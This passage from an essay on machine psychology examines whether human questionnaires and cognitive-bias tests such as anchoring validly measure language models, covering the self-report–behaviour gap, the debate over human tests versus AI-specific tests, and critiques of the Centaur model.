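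These scales were written for people, so their questions may not suit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026) tests this possibility with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the same five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500.

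On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were noisy, but consistent enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78. People and the judging models also agreed fairly well (0.51), so the replies contained visible differences. Caution is the strongest test because people rated it most consistently, and its correlation was −0.14. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but its confidence interval also includes zero, and models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12).

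Two other results matter for validating bias tests. For a trait called responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by the judging models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The questionnaire also had items that described a scenario and offered four responses. Models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same traits (average correlation −0.07), so changing the format alone changed which models scored high.

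### Does any cognitive bias score predict behaviour?

An anchoring test records what a model does with a number, which is already a kind of behaviour, whereas a questionnaire asks the model to describe itself. The failure of questionnaires therefore doesn't show that anchoring scores would fail too. But because it shows that a plausible, reliable score can be useless for prediction, researchers need to check whether anchoring scores predict behaviour.

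A limited search found no study that tests whether models' scores on anchoring, framing or conformity predict their behaviour in a separate, realistic task. Among the closest papers, *CogBias* (April 2026) warns that shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on judgement tests could distort medical triage and financial forecasts, but it does not test whether they do. Its 25 additional benchmarks check whether reducing a model's biases damages its other abilities. Malberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to consider a model's proneness to bias when choosing one, which assumes that the scores carry over to real decisions. They add that no benchmark replaces testing a model for its intended use.

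Researchers have tested claims that scales of sexism, racism and moral values, and models' descriptions of their own habits, predict how models behave. Nearly all of those claims failed. For the three classic biases, it is still an assumption that scores predict behaviour.

A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving the same 60 models an anchoring test with plainly random numbers and a budget task with an outdated figure, then correlating the results.

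The researcher would also have to rule out general ability, since able models may do better on both tasks. Suppose the anchoring score correlates with the budget error at 0.5, and both correlate with general ability at −0.7. The correlation that remains among models of equal ability is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02.

The anchoring score would then predict the budget error, but a company would learn almost nothing from it beyond what it could learn from an ordinary ability test.

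## The dispute over machine psychology

The gaps in the evidence leave open whether human tests can work on language models. In the meantime, some researchers want to keep adapting psychological experiments, with better controls, while others want to stop giving models human tests and build new tests instead.

### The case for experiments on behaviour

Psychologists study people and animals largely by changing a situation and recording what happens, which doesn't require looking inside the brain. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that this approach suits language models too, partly because a model's behaviour is what affects its users. Companies don't disclose the inner workings of many leading models, so outsiders can test them only through inputs and outputs. Even when researchers can look inside a model, they usually know too little about its components to predict complex behaviour.

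Some researchers prefer experiments to questionnaires. An experiment predicts one pattern of answers if the model has a certain property and another if it doesn't. A questionnaire asks the model to describe itself, and the answers change so easily with the prompt that they may hold only for that prompt. Tests of anchoring, framing and conformity are experiments, so this argument favors them.

Hagendorff and colleagues also criticise their own field. Many researchers had copied published tasks word for word, which risks contamination, or had used a few conveniently chosen prompts even though small wording changes can alter the result. Models can also favour whatever comes last in the prompt, words common in their training text, or the most frequent label among the examples. An anchor placed just before the request for an estimate, or a wrong answer repeated seven times, could therefore shift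 a model's answer for reasons that have little to do with human anchoring or conformity.

Their defence of psychological vocabulary is more debatable. They accept that words such as "creativity" and "personality" can mislead the public, and that people and machines work by different mechanisms. But they argue that such words can help explain a model's behaviour, as they do a person's, even if they don't correspond to any particular set of activations. That is reasonable when the word lets us predict something new. "This model is susceptible to anchoring" explains very little if it means only that the model's answers shifted in an anchoring test. It would explain more if it also let us predict that an old budget figure will distort the model's cost estimates, but researchers have yet to test that prediction.

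### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make the case against in the May 2026 revision of *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Their argument has three premises:

1. A psychological test is calibrated on a defined population.
2. Language models don't belong to that population.
3. Outside the population, a score lacks its usual meaning until somebody validates the test again.

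Critics argue that a model's score on a human test is not yet a measurement of the human trait. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse to measure, so a reading of zero would not mean that the arm was dead.

The comparison with a robot arm implies a stronger criticism than the argument supports. We know that a robot arm has no pulse, but we don't know whether a language model is susceptible to anchoring. Sühr and colleagues themselves write that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They call the mistake "ontological", which suggests an error about what exists, but their premises support only the conclusion that the score isn't sufficient evidence for the claim. A closer comparison would be a pulse monitor on an octopus, which has three hearts. The reading might well reflect something about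 the animal's circulation, but it would take further research to find out what.

The premise about calibration fits a personality questionnaire better than a bias experiment. Psychologists select questionnaire items by how people's answers correlate, and those correlations can be quite different in a model. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment compared the medians of two groups, without a scale, norms or individual scores. The premise does apply to later tests that give each person a score, such as Berthet's and Teovanović's. It also applies loosely to the original experiment, because the question about the United Nations works only on people who don't know the answer.

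Models don't belong to the human population, but a test can work outside the population it was calibrated on. A test calibrated on American adults may work perfectly well on Canadians, unless they differ in ways that affect the test. Whether models differ from humans in such ways probably varies between the three biases. Anchoring seems to require only a number and an uncertain estimate, and a model can have both without a body or a social life. Normative conformity involves wanting acceptance, so it depends on much more that a model could lack.

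The premise about validation holds for any comparison between people and models, because the comparison requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. But the results of an experiment on a model alone can be clear without measurement invariance.

### What a randomised comparison establishes

In the earlier question about household bicycles, the answers averaged 13 percentage points higher when the prompt mentioned 65 instead of 10. If every run starts a new conversation and chance can't account for the gap, the change of number caused it. The calculation uses no human sample, and it needs no calibrated trait scale because a percentage of households already has a meaning. This is the best reply to Sühr and colleagues, who supply part of it themselves when they point out that researchers can change one thing, such as the order of the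 options, and run the same model again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a person.

The robot arm example shows the limit of this reply. Suppose the arm's motor vibrates, and the pulse monitor displays 70 when the motor is on and 0 when it is off. An engineer could prove that the motor causes the reading by switching it on and off at random, and might also find that arms with high readings wear out sooner, even though none of the arms has a pulse.

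Similarly, the 13-point difference supports the behavioural claim for these prompts, and combined with results from other tasks it could help support the predictive claim. It can't establish the same-construct claim, because the experimenter randomised a piece of text, not the psychological process that the text is supposed to trigger. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees with X." This may change a model's answer simply because agreement often follows such a sentence in written text, so the change wouldn't show a concern for status or belonging.

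Even the behavioural claim needs careful wording, because a model may infer from one changed number that other things have changed too. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia (2023) in which a language model simulated shoppers. When a product's price was $8 instead of $5, the model's answers implied that the rest of the market, including competitors' prices, had also changed. As a result, simulated demand at first rose with the price. The price in the prompt caused the different answers, but the experiment had not isolated the effect of a higher price in an unchanged market. Telling the model about the experimental intervention produced more plausible demand. In a framing test, stating that a coin toss chose the wording would serve the same purpose, though it might also help the model recognise the test.

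Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard for such evidence from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that a study strongly supports a theory only if the theory had a real chance of failing it. In their example from image recognition, some methods produced plausible pictures of which parts of an image a network relied on, but researchers later found that networks with random weights gave similar pictures. Similarly, a shift toward an anchor is weak evidence of human-like anchoring, because copying, a preference for recent text and a sensible use of hints would also produce it. A riskier prediction, which follows from the selective accessibility account, would be that the shift shrinks when the model never compares the anchor with the quantity it is estimating.

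### More ambitious claims need more evidence

Lin offers a way between accepting human tests and rejecting them, in which the evidence required depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| What the researcher does with the model | What Lin requires | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it as a tool, for example to classify texts | Accuracy, and robustness to changes in the prompt | None, since the claim is about the texts |
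| Describes its behaviour | Reliable scores, controlled conditions, and evidence for any psychological label | Behavioural claim, or same-construct claim if the label refers to the human property |
| Simulates people with it | A match with human answers or effects that survives changes in prompt format, task and human sample | None exactly, since only the outputs have to match |
| Models human cognition with it | Evidence that its internal processes tell us something about people's | Same-mechanism claim |

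Bias studies often go wrong in how they describe behaviour. Researchers need a controlled comparison to say that a model's estimate rose by 13 points. If they say the model is "susceptible to anchoring", they add a psychological label, and Lin asks for evidence about the construct before anyone uses that label. Without that evidence, the result may be a "measurement phantom", a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon.

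Lin does not give the predictive claim its own level, but treats a score's links with other behaviour as one kind of evidence about what the score means. A company, however, could use a score to predict errors without caring what the score means.

In this framework the requirements accumulate, so someone who models cognition must also meet the standards for simulation. That is a sensible rule for how much evidence to demand, but a claim can be true even when those below it are false. Suppose a model starts from the anchor and adjusts too little, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do, but has learned far more about the United Nations than their participants had. Its estimates would look nothing like theirs, so it would fail as a simulation even though it shared the mechanism.

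### When a human standard is unfair

A respondent can fail a test without lacking what the test measures. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains this with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands may have hidden what they knew about gravity.

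Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly to models. In their view, researchers readily say that a model succeeded without competence, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having it. In one study, people beat language models at the grammar of deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models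 did as well as people or better.

A high or low score on a bias test doesn't establish how a model would behave under other conditions. A model may shift its answer toward an anchor because the prompt requires an immediate response, but not when it can reason first. Another may show no shift because it can already answer the question reliably, but be highly susceptible to anchors on questions it can't.

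Firestone recommends fairer comparisons, for example by putting machine-like limits on people. This would be easy for anchoring. People could read the sentence "The roulette wheel landed on 10" instead of watching a wheel, and then answer the question. If this changed the size of the effect, the text version's result would be the right one to compare with a model's.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a real capacity if it works differently from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. Memorising a large table of sums isn't enough, because the network will fail on sums outside the table.

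That argument supports the claim that a model can resist anchors, because ignoring an irrelevant number is a kind of success that a model may achieve in its own way. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model is anchored as people are. If "susceptibility to anchoring" covers any process that moves estimates toward an irrelevant number, then simply copying the number counts, and the same-construct claim becomes almost true by definition. If it covers only human processes such as selective recall, the same-construct claim becomes the same-mechanism claim. A definition between these two has to specify which processes count, and researchers who study bias in models rarely specify them.

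Comparisons can also be unfair to models when they overestimate human competence, a mistake that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Bias research is less prone to this mistake than most fields because its human baseline is a record of people's errors. But someone still makes it by calling a model unintelligent because a change of wording altered its choice, since such changes alter people's choices too.

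### Does predicting people's choices explain them?

Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, is very good at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained it on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (56%), and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets.

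*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies the disputed step as treating Centaur's success at prediction as a sign that the model and the human mind work alike. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the collection of experiments but object that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". They add that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Critics in a news report by O'Grady (2025) say that it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times.

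Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, explain that fitting the data isn't enough, because a theory also has to rule some things out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people's memories of events to become more available as time passes. A network trained like Centaur could probably learn that pattern if it were in the data, so its fit to the real pattern doesn't explain why people forget.

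They also point out that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the training data. This overstates its freedom to fit the data, because the extra training adjusted only a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of that total, or about ten per choice. Ten weights per choice still give the model a great deal of freedom to fit the data.

Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur is not equally good at everything. In a study where participants predicted other players' moves in economic games, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones, much like the people in the original study. This is evidence that Centaur has learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

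A more direct test is to remove information and see whether the predictions get worse. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, did this with the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order always to choose J, or deleted everything except the sequence of earlier choices. Centaur's predictions got worse every time, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it had only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

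The result with only the choices is the most damaging. A list of key presses contains nothing about the task, so predictions based on it can't reflect how people solved it. The false order is weaker evidence because Centaur was trained to predict participants, and the rest of the transcript showed a participant who had not followed the order. Ignoring it therefore led to the better prediction, whether or not Centaur had understood it.

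One could reply that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything. Musslick (2025) compares Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately without modelling how proteins fold. By that standard, Centaur only has to reproduce human behaviour, including in new experiments, and Musslick judges that it is not yet reliable enough. Orr and colleagues also note that nobody had given people the text-only versions of the experiments, so some differences between Centaur and people could come from the format.

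Good predictions can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people had chosen between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple strategy did not. These cases suggested that people were combining two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. A simple model that combined both rules fitted the data as well as Centaur did. That simple model provides the explanation, because it states how people use the ratings.

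Suppose that Centaur answered the United Nations question with exactly the human medians. The anchor might have influenced Centaur's own estimate, or Centaur might have predicted the anchor's effect on people without being influenced itself. A researcher could test which is true by asking Centaur to predict the answers of people who saw no number, while printing 65 at the top of the prompt as a page number. If Centaur is only predicting people, the page number should make no difference, because the participants never saw it. If its estimates rise anyway, the number is affecting Centaur itself.

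### What could replace anchoring?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define new constructs that usefully distinguish between models. Lin proposes "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming the human process behind it. Millière and Rathkopf would also start with human categories, but only as a guide to what to look for, and would revise them as researchers learn how models work.

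A replacement for anchoring might be called number carry-over, meaning the influence on a model's answers of a number that the prompt marks as irrelevant. It would help to measure copying separately from influence on the other answers. If a model repeats the number equally often whether it is high or low, then

total carry-over = c + (1 − c) × s,

where c is the share of answers that repeat the number, and s is the shift in the remaining answers divided by the distance between the two numbers. A model that copies 10% of the time and has an s of 0.10 gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. A model that never copies and has an s of 0.19 gets the same total. The difference matters in practice, because a program can easily flag an answer that repeats a number from the prompt, but can't easily detect an estimate that has moved partway toward it. Researchers could also compare random numbers with numbers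 from a reliable source, as Jhang did, to see whether the model distinguishes between them.

Most of the questions about anchoring would also apply to this construct. Researchers would have to show that models' scores hold up on new questions and in other answer formats, and that the scores predict errors in real tasks. Sühr and colleagues warn that a test may not measure the same thing even in two different language models. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a respondent and which models to sample.

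Tests made for models have a mixed record so far. Lin cites an inventory by Ma and colleagues (2025) that measures how positively or negatively a model responds to 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote, which is not surprising because both measure tone. The 300-item questionnaire about models' own habits gave very consistent scores, but they hardly correlated with how people rated the models' replies.

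A measure of number carry-over would avoid the same-construct claim because it would not assume that people have the same property. However, findings about people would no longer apply automatically to models, and those findings are a large part of the reason for borrowing human tests. Researchers could still use them as hypotheses, for example by testing whether a comparison question increases carry-over and whether a warning fails to reduce it.
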